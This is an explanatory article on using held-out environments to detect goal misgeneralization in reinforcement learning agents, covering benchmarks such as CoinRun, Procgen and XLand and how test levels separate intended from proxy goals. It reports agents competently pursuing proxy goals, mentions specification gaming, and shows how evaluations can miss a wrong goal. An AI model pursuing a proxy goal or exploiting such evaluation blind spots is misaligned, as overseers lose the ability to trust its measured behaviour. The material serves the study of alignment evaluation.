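# Held-out environments as tests of learned goals

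## What are held-out environments, and what is a learned goal?

A held-out environment is a setting that researchers reserve for testing an AI agent. They do not train the agent there, or use the setting to tune it or choose between versions of it. Machine learning researchers have long tested models on unseen data, usually to measure whether a skill carries over to new cases. AI safety researchers use the same method to study what a trained agent pursues when its surroundings change, because an agent can keep its skills in a new environment and still pursue a goal its designers never intended.

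Suppose a robot drives through simulated warehouses, and its designers reward it for fetching a parcel, which it picks up on contact. In every training warehouse the parcel happens to lie right beside a red door, and after enough practice the robot fetches it every time. The robot may have learned to seek parcels, but it would do equally well if it had learned to seek red doors, since driving to the door also collects the parcel. Testing it in a warehouse with the parcel and the door at opposite ends might show which goal it learned. Testing it in new warehouses that keep the parcel beside the red door would not, however many there were.

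*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) describes a hypothetical agent similar to the robot. The agent earns a reward for reaching a door, in mazes where all the doors happen to be red. It then moves to mazes with blue doors and with red objects that are not doors. There it might go to the blue doors, navigate just as reliably to the red objects, or, as a footnote adds, fail to generalize at all.

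### Policies, levels and contexts

The robot learns by reinforcement learning. *Part 1* of OpenAI's introductory course describes this as learning by trial and error. At each step the agent receives an observation, which may show only part of its surroundings, and takes an action. The environment then produces a reward, a number that scores what just happened. A *policy* is the rule that turns observations into actions. In the systems discussed here it is usually a neural network, and training adjusts the network's parameters. An *episode* is one run from a starting point to an end, such as when the robot touches the parcel or runs out of time. The *return* is the total reward over an episode, often with later rewards counted for less. Training searches for a policy with the highest possible average return.

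Reward shapes the policy during training, but a finished policy normally runs without it. Hubinger and colleagues stress that the agent's actions then no longer depend on the objective used to select it. Those actions depend on whatever rule the network has learned, and nothing corrects that rule if it leads the agent away from parcels in a new warehouse.

A *level* is one instance of an environment, such as one floor plan with the parcel, the door and the robot's starting point in particular places. Designers usually generate levels with a program rather than drawing them by hand. The program typically starts from a random number called a *seed*, and the same seed produces the same level each time.

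Hallak, Di Castro and Mannor (2015) supplied the mathematics for such collections of levels in *Contextual Markov Decision Processes*. The standard model of a single environment is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function, a distribution over starting states, and the probability of each next state given the current state and action. ("Markov" means that earlier history doesn't change those probabilities.) The contextual version adds a set of contexts $C$ and assigns each context $c$ its own decision process $\mathcal{M}(c)$. These processes share states and actions but can differ in rewards, transitions and starting states. Hallak and colleagues had websites in mind, where a visitor's age or device influences behaviour throughout a visit, although the site may never observe either.

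For a game or a simulator, the context is whatever fixes the level. In *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021) treat it as a seed, an identification number or a list of parameters, and require it to stay constant within an episode. Researchers pick one set of contexts for training, $C_{\text{train}}$, and another for testing, $C_{\text{test}}$. The agent gets no further training on the test contexts, which is what "zero-shot" means. In Procgen, a suite of procedurally generated games from OpenAI, researchers usually train an agent on 200 fixed seeds and test it on the full distribution of levels.

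In the warehouse case, the context sets the floor plan, the positions of the parcel and the door, and the door's colour. Every context in $C_{\text{train}}$ puts the parcel and door together. A test set can consist entirely of unseen contexts and still keep them together, because the formalism only requires a choice of two sets and doesn't specify which differences between them matter.

### The generalization gap

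The common summary of such a test is the generalization gap, the average return on training levels minus the average return on test levels. Kirk and colleagues write it, for a policy $\pi$, as

$$\text{GenGap}(\pi) = R(\pi, \mathcal{M}|_{C_{\text{train}}}) - R(\pi, \mathcal{M}|_{C_{\text{test}}}),$$

where $R$ is the expected return averaged over the contexts in the set. If the robot earns 1 for a fetched parcel and 0 otherwise, and succeeds in 98% of training episodes and 90% of test episodes, the gap is 0.08.

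A policy can have a small gap and still perform badly. Suppose a second robot drives about at random and bumps into the parcel in 5% of episodes, in old and new warehouses alike. Its gap is zero, even though it fails in the other 95%. Kirk and colleagues make the same point about random policies and add that a test set can be easier than the training set, which shrinks the gap for reasons unrelated to learning. They recommend reporting both the gap and the test return. It also helps to know the *random floor*, the return that a randomly acting policy gets on the same levels. Here the floor is 0.05, so a robot with that return has done no better than chance.

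A large gap has a different weakness, which is that it doesn't show why the robot failed. Suppose the parcel and the red door are at opposite ends of the building, and the first robot's success rate drops from 98% to 5%. The gap would be 0.93 whether the robot drove straight to the red door and parked there or got so confused by the new layout that it spun in a corner. The return shows only that the parcel stayed where it was, so someone has to look at what the robot did instead.

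### What it means to attribute a goal

Saying that the robot's learned goal is "reach red doors" means that, across some range of levels, it behaves like a competent seeker of red doors. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) similarly defines a model's behaviour as consistent with a goal in a given setting if the model performs the corresponding task well there without further tuning. The model need not represent the goal internally or "desire" it. This definition is inspired by the intentional stance, the philosopher Daniel Dennett's name for predicting a system's behaviour by treating it as though it had beliefs and aims.

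Under this definition, several goals can fit the same behaviour. In the training warehouses, the robot's behaviour is consistent with both seeking parcels and seeking red doors, and we should not assume that one of them must already be the real goal. Behaviour can distinguish between them only in levels where the two goals lead to different actions. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) gives the usual names for these goals. The *intended goal* is what the designers want pursued, and a *proxy goal* encourages similar behaviour in training but not in new environments.

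Hubinger and colleagues use a more demanding term, "mesa-objective", for an objective that a trained network represents explicitly and uses to search among possible actions. They call the objective that a system appears to optimize, when observed from outside, its "behavioral objective". Held-out levels give direct evidence about the behavioral objective but only indirect evidence about the mesa-objective. A behavioral objective can also be trivial, as in their example of a bottle cap, which perfectly optimizes the objective of behaving like a bottle cap.

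A goal attributed to an agent from its behaviour should predict choices that were used neither to train the agent nor to infer the goal. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) tested 108 small maze agents in this way. Training had rewarded each agent for reaching an object of a particular colour and shape, with only one object in the maze at a time. In the test, every maze held two objects, and Brown and Young recorded which one the agent reached first, over 100 episodes for each of 276 pairs. Training had not settled these choices, so they could have been erratic. However, one score per object, fitted to three quarters of an agent's pairs, correctly predicted the more frequent choice in 89.73% of the remaining pairs. These are toy mazes, but choices this regular can fairly be called preferences.

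Some philosophers doubt that any such measurement can be objective. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) consider a mouse that runs towards cheese. Its goal could be this piece of cheese or any piece, and it might or might not settle for cheese that it could claim now but only eat later. Each condition defines a slightly different goal, and the observed run fits all of them. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a measure of goal-directedness only shows how well a formal model fits the system it describes.

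The objection is sound against attempts to identify *the* goal of an agent from its behaviour, but it is weaker against comparisons between named candidates. If a level separates parcels from red doors and the robot goes competently to one of them, we can tell which of the two it pursues. Testing whether it pursues any parcel or only brown ones requires a different level. A held-out test therefore supports conclusions only about the alternatives that its levels separate.

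### Three outcomes in a new environment

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) write in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* that no established method yet attributes goals to agents reliably, partly because consistent failure may reflect a missing ability rather than a missing goal. The warehouse test therefore has three possible results. The robot may cross the building and fetch the parcel, which is the *intended behaviour*. It may get stuck among the shelves, which is a *capability failure*. Or it may steer around every obstacle, pass the parcel and stop at the red door, which is *goal misgeneralization*, the competent pursuit of a proxy goal in a new environment after training on a correct reward.

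Shah and colleagues illustrate all three with a simulated agent that must visit coloured spheres in an order it does not know at the start. During training, a partner bot visited them in the correct order, and the agent learned to follow it.

- When the researchers flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map, a capability failure.
- When they swapped in a partner that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed that partner skilfully through the obstacles and collected penalty after penalty, although it could observe its own rewards. Here the goal had misgeneralized.
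- The intended behaviour, which the agent did not show, would have been to notice the first penalty, leave the partner and explore.

The misdirected agent also did worse than an incapable one would have. Following the bad partner led to a clearly negative total, while standing still or moving at random usually earns 0 or 1. The main reason to distinguish the two failures is that a skilled agent with the wrong goal can end up further from what its designers wanted than an agent with no skill.

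Shah and colleagues also require that the agent be able to achieve the intended goal in the new setting. A robot that can recognize a parcel only when a red door stands behind it has arguably lost a skill, even if its drive to the door looks purposeful. Formal tests of goal-directedness try to make such judgements less subjective.

### Why a correct reward is not enough

Goal misgeneralization differs from a badly written reward, though the two can look alike from outside. If the designers had mistakenly rewarded the robot for touching red doors, a robot that ignored parcels would be doing what its reward encouraged, and the fault would lie in the specification. Safety researchers call this *reward misspecification*, or *specification gaming* when an agent exploits the flaw. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish the two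 by how the unwanted behaviour scores on the reward function used in training. It scores highly if that reward was misspecified, but poorly if the goal misgeneralized.

Even with a correct reward, the training levels leave the goal underdetermined. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) calls this "goal-environment ambiguity", which occurs when two goals have the same set of optimal policies under every training distribution. It proves that if a training method may output any agent that is fully capable in such an environment, it may output one that pursues the unintended goal elsewhere and does very poorly by the intended standard. The theorem does not establish how likely this is. The goal a network actually learns depends on what its architecture and training procedure make easy to learn, and partly on chance.

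It can be hard to tell whether a case is misspecification, because that depends on what feedback the model received in training. Shah and colleagues leave the case of InstructGPT undecided. This early OpenAI language model was tuned on human ratings to be helpful, truthful and harmless, but it gave detailed advice on shoplifting. Perhaps the ratings hardly covered harmful requests, and the goal "give an informative answer" fitted the ratings that existed. But the raters had been told to put helpfulness first during training, so they may well have preferred the shoplifting advice, in which case the feedback itself was at fault.

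### Where the distinction came from

The idea predates its name. *2-D Robustness*, a 2019 note by Vladimir Mikulik, one of Hubinger's co-authors, traces it to the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. In 2018, Christiano distinguished "benign" failures, where a system performs poorly in a novel situation, from "malign" ones, where it competently pursues an unintended goal. Mikulik recast this distinction as two axes, capability and alignment, and concluded that making an agent's skills more robust is an improvement only if its goal is equally robust. A few months earlier, Hubinger and colleagues had described the same split, using "pseudo-aligned" for a system whose own objective agrees with the training objective on past data but not reliably beyond it.

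These arguments came without experiments. Langosco and colleagues provided the first demonstrations in trained agents. In the best known, an agent playing CoinRun runs to the end of the level and mostly ignores the coin. An earlier workshop abstract, Langosco di Langosco and Sharkey's *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, called the phenomenon an "objective robustness failure". Rohin Shah proposed "goal misgeneralization", and Langosco and colleagues adopted it, partly to prevent confusion with reward misspecification. Shah and colleagues then extended the definition beyond reinforcement learning to any learning system, including language models that pick up a task from a few examples in a prompt. Brown and Young use the broader term "goal generalisation" and ask whether one can predict from an agent's training history which goal will appear in an unfamiliar environment.

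## How are environments divided into training and test sets?

For a long time, most reinforcement learning researchers tested agents on the same games they had trained them on. The standard testbed was the Arcade Learning Environment, a collection of Atari games in which an agent meets nearly the same situations every time it plays, so a high score could reflect either skill or a memorized series of moves. One benchmark split the levels of *Sonic the Hedgehog* into a training set and a test set, but the game had too few levels to train on. Agents struggled with the unseen levels, and it was hard to measure progress.

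### Measuring overfitting with CoinRun and Procgen

Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, got around the shortage by writing CoinRun, a game in which a program generates each level from one of $2^{32}$ possible seeds. A character starts at the far left of a level and must get past obstacles to a single coin at the far right. The coin gives the only reward. An episode ends when the character takes the coin, dies or reaches the limit of 1,000 steps.

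Cobbe and colleagues trained agents on eight sets of levels, ranging in size from 100 to 16,000, and a ninth agent on an unlimited supply. Each agent trained for 256 million time steps and then played unseen levels from the same generator, with no further training. They repeated the experiment five times with new training sets, and compared a small image-processing network with a deeper one. The table gives the average percentage of levels solved for some of the training sets.

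| Training levels | Small network, training levels | Small network, unseen levels | Deeper network, training levels | Deeper network, unseen levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 500 | 97.9 | 70.5 | 99.2 | 80.3 |
| 1,000 | 95.7 | 72.5 | 97.7 | 84.8 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Unlimited | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

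With 100 training levels, both the small network and the deeper one solved almost every level they were trained on but only two thirds of the new ones. With 4,000 levels, the deeper network had nearly closed this gap, while the small network still had a gap of about 12 percentage points, so overfitting depends on the network as well as the number of levels. Standard methods for reducing overfitting, such as dropout (switching off random parts of the network during training), also narrowed the gap. Adding randomness to the agent's actions during training helped more than any of them.

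None of this shows which goal the agents learned. In every CoinRun level, training or test, the coin is at the far right, so seeking coins and heading right go together, just as the parcel and the red door did. The original experiments also included a harder game, CoinRun-Platforms, which scatters several coins at random over the level, so running to the end wouldn't be enough. But most later work used the simpler game, and Langosco and colleagues had to alter it to move the coin.

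Most of the same team then extended the design to 16 games in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019), which introduced Procgen and a standard procedure for training and testing. The easy setting uses 200 training levels and 25 million time steps of practice. The hard setting, which is the default, uses 500 levels and 200 million steps. Both settings test agents on the full distribution of levels, of which the training levels are a negligible share.

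Agents overfitted to small training sets in almost all the games, and some needed as many as 10,000 training levels to close the gap between training and test performance. One experiment imitated the older practice of having agents play a fixed sequence of levels, reaching each level only after completing the one before. The agents became competent at the first several levels in most games, but when they were tested on levels in random order, their performance showed that they had learned almost nothing about the game in general.

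Since the 16 games score on different scales, Procgen rescales each return $R$ to

$$R_{\text{norm}} = \frac{R - R_{\min}}{R_{\max} - R_{\min}},$$

where $R_{\max}$ is roughly the best achievable return and $R_{\min}$ is what a policy earns after training with its view of the screen masked. In CoinRun these are 10 and 5. A policy that cannot see anything therefore still gets about half the maximum reward, which makes the two thirds in the first row of the table look less impressive (although Procgen's CoinRun is a slightly different version). It also means that an agent can collect a good many coins without ever noticing one.

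### Splits by seed

In a game like this, the seed is the only handle that researchers have on the generator. Kirk and colleagues point out that they then have just one real choice to make, which is how many levels to train on. Their survey lists three protocols:

- Train on a single level and test on the full distribution. Kirk and colleagues found no purely seed-based benchmark that does this, probably because it is so hard.
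- Train on a small set of levels, few enough for the agent to overfit to them, and test on the full distribution, as in Procgen.
- Train on everything except a few levels, and test on those. Researchers commonly do this with MiniGrid, a family of small grid worlds, and with an environment built on the dungeon game NetHack.

The last of these is a weak test of generalization, since it only rules out memorization. But Kirk and colleagues want it to become the default throughout reinforcement learning, because researchers previously tested agents by default in the same environment they were trained in.

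The three protocols share a weakness as tests of goals. The same program generates the training and test levels, so any regularity written into it holds in both. In CoinRun the coin is always at the end of the level, and so is the rewarded mushroom in Procgen's Ninja. In Climber the last platform always holds a star, and Leaper, a version of Frogger, has more lanes of river when it has more lanes of road. A new seed changes the layout but not these regularities, so a researcher could search through every seed and never find a CoinRun level with the coin somewhere else.

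### Splits by factor

Other environments let the designer set particular properties directly. Kirk and colleagues call such environments "controllable", and each adjustable property is a *factor of variation*. For each factor, the designer can train on one value, on several or on the whole range, and then test inside or outside what the agent has seen. The survey's example is a simulator with adjustable friction and gravity. In training, friction varies between 0.5 and 1 while gravity stays at 1, or gravity varies between 0.5 and 1 while friction stays at 1. Three kinds of test are then possible:

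- *Interpolation* stays within the conditions of training, for instance with friction at 0.5 and gravity at 1.
- *Combinatorial interpolation* puts familiar values together in a new way. With both at 0.5, each value is familiar but the agent has never met the pair.
- *Extrapolation* uses values outside the training range, such as friction at 1.1 and gravity at 1.5.

The same scheme works for the warehouse robot from the previous section. Suppose its designers can set the parcel's colour and its distance from the red door. They train the robot in many floor plans, with brown parcels at 0 or 10 metres from the door but white parcels only at 0 metres.

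| Parcel colour | 0 m from the red door | 10 m from the red door | 20 m from the red door |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brown | Train; test interpolation | Train; test interpolation | Test extrapolation |
| White | Train; test interpolation | Test a new combination | Test extrapolation |
| Green | Test extrapolation | Test extrapolation | Test extrapolation (both factors) |

An interpolation test in the three training cells uses floor plans that the robot has not seen. A test with a brown parcel 5 metres from the door would also count as interpolation, because 5 metres lies between two distances used in training. No colour lies between brown and white in this way, because the designers treat colours as unordered labels.

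If the designers could choose only a seed, they could not decide which cells to use for training and which for testing. Suppose the generator can produce all nine cells. A robot trained on one level would then see a single cell in training and all nine in the test. A robot trained on a few levels would see whichever cells those seeds happened to produce. A robot trained on all but a few levels would see all nine cells in both training and testing.

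Kirk and colleagues also rank these tests by difficulty. Interpolation along an ordered factor such as distance is probably the easiest, followed by new combinations of unordered values such as colours, then extrapolation along an ordered factor. They rank extrapolation to an unseen label, like the green parcel, as the hardest. They argue that standard methods give no reason to expect correct behaviour on entirely unseen values, so a policy that succeeds there must rely on something else, such as prior knowledge or assumptions in its design.

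The ranking orders tests by how hard they are for the agent, but a harder test does not always reveal more about the agent's goal. Suppose the robot has learned to fetch a brown parcel if there is one and otherwise to drive to the red door. This rule earns full reward in all three training cells. It also succeeds with a green parcel at 0 metres, which is classed as an extrapolation test, because driving to the door collects the parcel. The rule fails with a white parcel at 10 metres, which is ranked as easier.

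Many current splits fall between these categories because they change how often a value occurs rather than whether it occurs. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a 13-by-13 grid called DarkRoom, where an agent starts at the centre and must find a hidden goal among hidden obstacles. The sampling weight of a cell $x$ is proportional to $\exp(\alpha\, d(x,c))$, where $d(x,c)$ is its distance from the centre $c$. For training, $\alpha = -0.5$, so a cell at distance 6 has about a twentieth of the weight of the centre cell. The 103 training goals therefore cluster in the middle, while the 32 test goals are all new and tend to lie near the edge. An agent that has learned to look near the centre would do well in training and badly in the test. The designers could create this split only because they control where the goal is placed.

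### Holding out whole families of tasks

All the splits so far keep the task the same and change the levels. Researchers can also hold out entire tasks, so that the agent has never practised what the test requires. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) describes the most ambitious attempt in a game-like world, a 3D environment called XLand that was built at DeepMind.

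An XLand task combines a landscape with objects in it, a goal for each player and a set of other players. Goals consist of simple relations, such as "hold a purple sphere" or "see the opponent", joined by "and", "or" and "not". A player earns 1 point for each time step in which its goal is true. With about 200 such relations, and goals of up to three options with three relations each, there are more than $10^{18}$ goals. Almost any random draw would be new in the literal sense, so Stooke and colleagues needed a measure of how different two goals are. If $\phi(s)$ lists which relations are true in state $s$, and $N_\phi$ is the number of such lists that can occur, then the distance between goals $g_i$ and $g_j$ is

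$$\lVert g_i - g_j\rVert = \frac{\#\{\phi(s) : r_{g_i}(s) \neq r_{g_j}(s)\}}{N_\phi},$$

the fraction of cases in which one goal pays and the other does not. Take "hold the sphere" and "hold the sphere while near the pyramid". Two relations give four cases, and the goals disagree in only one of them, when the player holds the sphere away from the pyramid. Their distance is 0.25.

The team generated a test set of 11,746 tasks by combining each of 1,678 pairings of a landscape and a game with seven different co-players. A separate validation set, used to guide training, excluded any game or landscape within a certain distance of the test set. No training task could match a task in either set. The researchers also designed 42 tasks by hand and kept them out of all training. These include versions of hide and seek, capture the flag and king of the hill, as well as physical puzzles such as stopping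 a sphere from rolling onto a particular floor.

The final agent earned some reward in 95% of the test tasks and in every evaluation task that humans can solve. This is an easy standard to meet, since one successful time step is enough. Average return is a more informative measure. On the hand-designed tasks, the agent averaged 585 out of a possible 900, which is at least 65% of what an optimal policy could get.

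A held-out seed tests whether a policy for one game works on another layout, while a held-out XLand task tests whether the agent can act well under a reward rule it has never seen. But the new rules use familiar relations and objects, so many of them arguably test combination more than extrapolation, in Kirk and colleagues' terms.

A bigger difference for the study of learned goals is that the XLand agent receives its goal as an input at every step. It needs this input because no single policy can be right for both roles in hide and seek unless something indicates which role applies. CoinRun agents never receive a statement of the goal and have to learn it from rewards in training. XLand therefore shows how well an agent carries out a goal given in a formal notation it was trained on, but not which goal an agent would form if the training tasks allowed several.

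ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) gives the agent no instructions either. It consists of hand-designed puzzle games, each with at least six levels, and the player has to work out what counts as winning. To check that two games differ, the designers look for one program that solves both. If that program is at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined, the games are probably too similar. The foundation also argues that private test games should come from a different distribution from the public ones, since a developer can now generate millions of practice tasks that resemble the public set. In March 2026 the leading AI systems scored below 1%. In September, *Witness* (2026) cited a report of about 99% on the public games, but developers can tune their systems on those games, so the games are no longer strictly held out.

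Agents can still fail on new task families. Meta-World, a set of 50 simulated robot-arm tasks, has a standard split with 45 for training and 5 for testing. The agent in *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2026) failed to generalize to the five test tasks, even with several episodes in which to adapt. It did adapt when the researchers added a new reward for reaching a hidden target in all 50 environments, which required only movements it already knew. This suggests that it failed on the test tasks because it lacked the skills they required, rather than because their rewards were new.

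Establishing that a test family is new can take some care. ALFWorld and ScienceWorld, two text-based environments for language-model agents, come with official test sets. *Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agents* (2026) notes that these sets hold out individual tasks within each type, which keeps the test close to training, so the paper instead holds out all tasks of the harder types. *Multi$^2$* (2026) divides tasks by goal template, and had to redraw ScienceWorld's split because training and test tasks could share a template. Some benchmarks have no official split. *Vintix II* (2026) chose its own test environments from a collection of control problems, preferring ones with a counterpart in training that had the same actions and observations. This is a sensible way to study transfer, but it makes the test easier, and readers can't tell that from the score alone.

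### What the benchmarks can vary

In the 2023 edition of their survey, Kirk and colleagues classified 55 environments by what differs between levels.

| What varies | Environments | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state, such as layout and object positions | 42 | 76% |
| Observations, such as colours and camera angle | 29 | 53% |
| Reward | 20 | 36% |
| Dynamics, such as friction | 19 | 35% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because most environments vary several things at once. Ten vary only observations, nine vary only the starting state, one varies only the dynamics, and none varies only the reward. Of the 55 environments, 21 (38%) use seed-based generation, sometimes alongside factors that the researcher can control.

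Kirk and colleagues think that relying on seeds alone holds research back. If an agent does badly on new Procgen levels, the score doesn't show whether the layout, the enemies or the background caused the trouble. To find out, researchers have to label the generated levels or work through the generator's code, and setting a factor to a chosen value is usually harder than identifying its value in an existing level. It is also hard to confirm that a test level contains a new combination of factors. Kirk and colleagues recommend keeping generators, which are often the only practical source of variety, but combining them with direct control. MiniHack does this by letting researchers specify the parts of a level that matter to them and randomize the rest.

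They also call for more environments with varying rewards. Agents that take instructions need these, but a test for a proxy goal should keep the reward the same as in training. A modified CoinRun level, for example, changes only the coin's position, which counts as variation in the starting state, and keeps the coin's value the same. Three quarters of the environments already vary the starting state. Researchers testing for a proxy goal need one that lets them control the particular factors that occurred together in training.

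Newer benchmarks give researchers more control over the environments. *C-Procgen* (Tan, Wang and Wang, 2023) exposes more than 200 parameters in the generators of all 16 Procgen games, including map size, the agent's speed and the rewards. The games take only about 10% longer to run. But Tan and colleagues list the lack of an evaluation protocol as a limitation, and warn that results from different studies may be hard to compare if they use different settings.

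The missing case, in which only the reward varies, now exists too. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls it "task generalisation", and *Building2Building* (Taboga, Veilleux and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for heating and cooling control, includes it as one of four standard settings. The benchmark has 6,000 generated buildings for simulation, 1,000 for each of six types. In the "goal adaptation" setting, the building and its controls stay the same between training and test while the reward changes. The six versions of the reward combine one of three target temperatures (constant, following the building's occupancy, or random) with either a penalty for energy use or no penalty.

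The random temperatures come close to a test of learned goals, although Taboga and colleagues describe them only as making the task harder. When the target follows occupancy, it also tends to follow the clock, and the controller can observe both. It might learn to match the target, or just to warm the building on weekday mornings. Random targets break that link, so a researcher could train a controller on the occupancy schedule, test it on random targets and see which of the two goals it follows. The benchmark includes both kinds of target, but the researcher would still have to choose which link to break and check that the two candidate goals then call for different actions.

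## When can a test environment tell two possible goals apart?

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* decides whether a level can tell two goals apart by comparing the best policies for each. In its running example, the designers reward a mouse for reaching a piece of cheese in a maze. The cheese is in the top-left corner in nearly all the training mazes, so a mouse that heads for that corner does just as well.

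### Distinguishing levels

Let $R$ be the intended goal and $\tilde{R}$ the proxy goal, both written as reward functions. Let $V^R(\pi;\theta)$ be the average return that a policy $\pi$ earns in level $\theta$ when $R$ sets the rewards. A level is *non-distinguishing* if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the intended goal:

$$\arg\max_{\pi} V^{\tilde{R}}(\pi;\theta) \subseteq \arg\max_{\pi} V^{R}(\pi;\theta).$$

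A level is *$C$-distinguishing* if at least one policy that is optimal for the proxy goal falls more than $C$ short of the best possible return for the intended goal:

$$V^{R}(\pi;\theta) < \max_{\pi'} V^{R}(\pi';\theta) - C \quad \text{for some } \pi \in \arg\max_{\pi'} V^{\tilde{R}}(\pi';\theta).$$

The constant $C$ sets how large a loss has to be before it counts. If $C$ is 0, every level belongs to one class or the other, but with a larger $C$ some levels belong to neither. In another of the paper's games, the mouse needs keys to open chests, and the proxy goal is to collect keys. A 20-step detour for a spare key delays the next chest and reduces that chest's reward by about 2%. If a level had three chests and that delay were the only loss from pursuing the proxy goal, the level would be neither non-distinguishing nor 0.1-distinguishing.

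The paper mainly studies what happens when such levels are rare in training and common in deployment. In a *proxy-distinguishing distribution shift*, a share $\alpha$ of the training levels and a larger share $\beta$ of the deployment levels are $C$-distinguishing, and all the others are non-distinguishing. The worrying case is when $\alpha$ is close to 0 and $\beta$ is close to 1. An agent can then pursue the proxy goal through almost all of its training without losing any reward, but lose reward on almost every level in deployment.

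### A worked maze

Take an open grid of five by five squares with the mouse at the bottom right. The mouse moves one square per step. Reaching the cheese earns 1 and ends the episode, and each step after the first multiplies that reward by $\gamma = 0.999$, so cheese reached in $d$ steps is worth $\gamma^{d-1}$. The corner goal would pay 1 the first time the mouse enters the top-left corner. (The paper has the same rules and discount rate, but its mazes measure 13 by 13, with random walls and a limit of 128 steps.)

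Suppose the cheese is in the top-left corner, eight steps away. The best possible return is $0.999^7$, or about 0.993. A corner-seeking mouse takes one of the same shortest paths and gets the same return.

If the cheese is moved to the top-right corner, four steps from the mouse, the best possible return is $0.999^3$, or 0.997. A corner-seeker can go left along the bottom and up the side, reach the top-left corner after eight steps, and push against the wall until time runs out. It earns 0 without touching the cheese, so the level is $C$-distinguishing for any $C$ below 0.997.

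However, the corner goal doesn't specify what the mouse should do after it reaches the corner. Another corner-seeking policy might continue to the cheese, arrive after 12 steps and earn 0.989. This policy does just as well on the proxy goal and almost perfectly on the intended one. The paper's full term is "possibly proxy $C$-distinguishing" because only some of the policies that are optimal for the proxy need to do badly on the intended goal.

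Walls produce two further cases:

| Maze | Best return for the cheese goal | Returns of policies optimal for the corner goal | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the top-left corner | 0.993 | 0.993 | Non-distinguishing |
| Cheese at the top right | 0.997 | 0 to 0.989 | Distinguishing |
| Cheese at the top right, walled off | 0 | 0 | Non-distinguishing |
| Cheese at the top right, top-left corner walled off | 0.997 | 0 to 0.997 | Distinguishing |

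When walls enclose the cheese, every policy gets a return of 0. In the paper's generators, random walls cut off the cheese in about 7% of mazes when the cheese is placed at random and about 18% when it is in the corner. A return of 0 therefore means little until someone checks that the mouse could have reached the cheese.

The last row shows that a level can meet the definition of distinguishing and still be a poor test. If the mouse can't reach the corner, every policy is equally good for the corner goal, including random wandering, so a low return there wouldn't be evidence that the mouse wanted the corner. The definition suits the paper's purpose of identifying levels where training could penalize pursuit of the proxy. A tester needs a stricter definition, which requires that *every* policy that is optimal for the proxy does badly on the intended goal.

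A designer can create such a level by making the agent choose between two objects. In a third game from the paper, the maze contains cheese and a dish, and the episode ends when the mouse reaches either one. If the objects are in different places and the mouse can reach both, a mouse that seeks the dish always ends the episode without the cheese and earns 0. Evaluators can also record which object the agent reaches first, as Brown and Young did, instead of relying on the return.

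The tester also has to allow for a mouse reaching the cheese by accident, since a mouse that has only seen cheese in the corner may not avoid it elsewhere. The open grid has 70 shortest paths from the bottom right to the top left. Only one passes through the top right square, but 36 pass through the central square. If a mouse chose among these paths at random and ignored the cheese completely, it would still appear to succeed about half the time when the cheese was in the center. Langosco and colleagues dealt with the same problem in CoinRun by measuring how often an agent would hit an invisible coin.

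### Why fresh seeds may reveal nothing

No seed moves the coin in the original CoinRun, but other generators might occasionally produce a distinguishing level. If such levels make up a share $\alpha$ of the total, the probability that $n$ independently generated test levels include none is

$$(1-\alpha)^n.$$

If a share $\alpha = 0.001$ of levels distinguish the two goals, a test of $n = 1{,}000$ randomly drawn levels has about a 37% chance of including none of them. The tester would need about 3,000 levels for a 95% chance of seeing at least one, or about 300,000 if $\alpha = 0.00001$, the smallest positive share in the paper's experiments.

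Seeing one is not the same as noticing it. Suppose returns run from 0 to 1, and an agent behaves perfectly in non-distinguishing levels but earns nothing in distinguishing ones. Let $V^*$ be the best possible average return over all levels, and let $V^*_{\text{dist}}$ be the best possible average over the distinguishing levels alone. The agent's average return is then

$$V^* - \alpha V^*_{\text{dist}} \geq V^* - \alpha.$$

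So the wrong goal lowers the average by at most $\alpha$, or 0.001 in this example, which is much less than the ordinary noise in a test. If a warehouse robot fetches the parcel in about 90% of 1,000 test levels, the measured rate has a standard error of nearly one percentage point, while the wrong goal would lower it by at most a tenth of a point. Of the 100 or so failures, perhaps one would be a trip to the red door.

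The generalization gap, which is training return minus test return, doesn't reveal a wrong goal either if the training and test levels come from the same generator. Both sets then contain the same share of distinguishing levels on average, so the agent loses the same amount of return on each, and the loss cancels in the subtraction. An agent with entirely the wrong goal could have a gap of zero and a nearly perfect score.

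Designers who control the position of the cheese can avoid this problem by deliberately making distinguishing levels. For one maze layout, *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* describes 122 levels that differ only in where the cheese is. The researchers ran each trained agent in every level and mapped its average return by cheese position. Some agents had "blind spots", positions where they failed to collect the cheese even though they succeeded elsewhere. A single average over the 122 levels would not have shown where these were.

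### Separation applies to named goals

A level may separate one pair of goals but not another. In CoinRun, moving the coin away from the end of the level separates "get the coin" from both "move right" and "go to the wall at the end". It doesn't separate those two from each other, because moving right leads to the wall.

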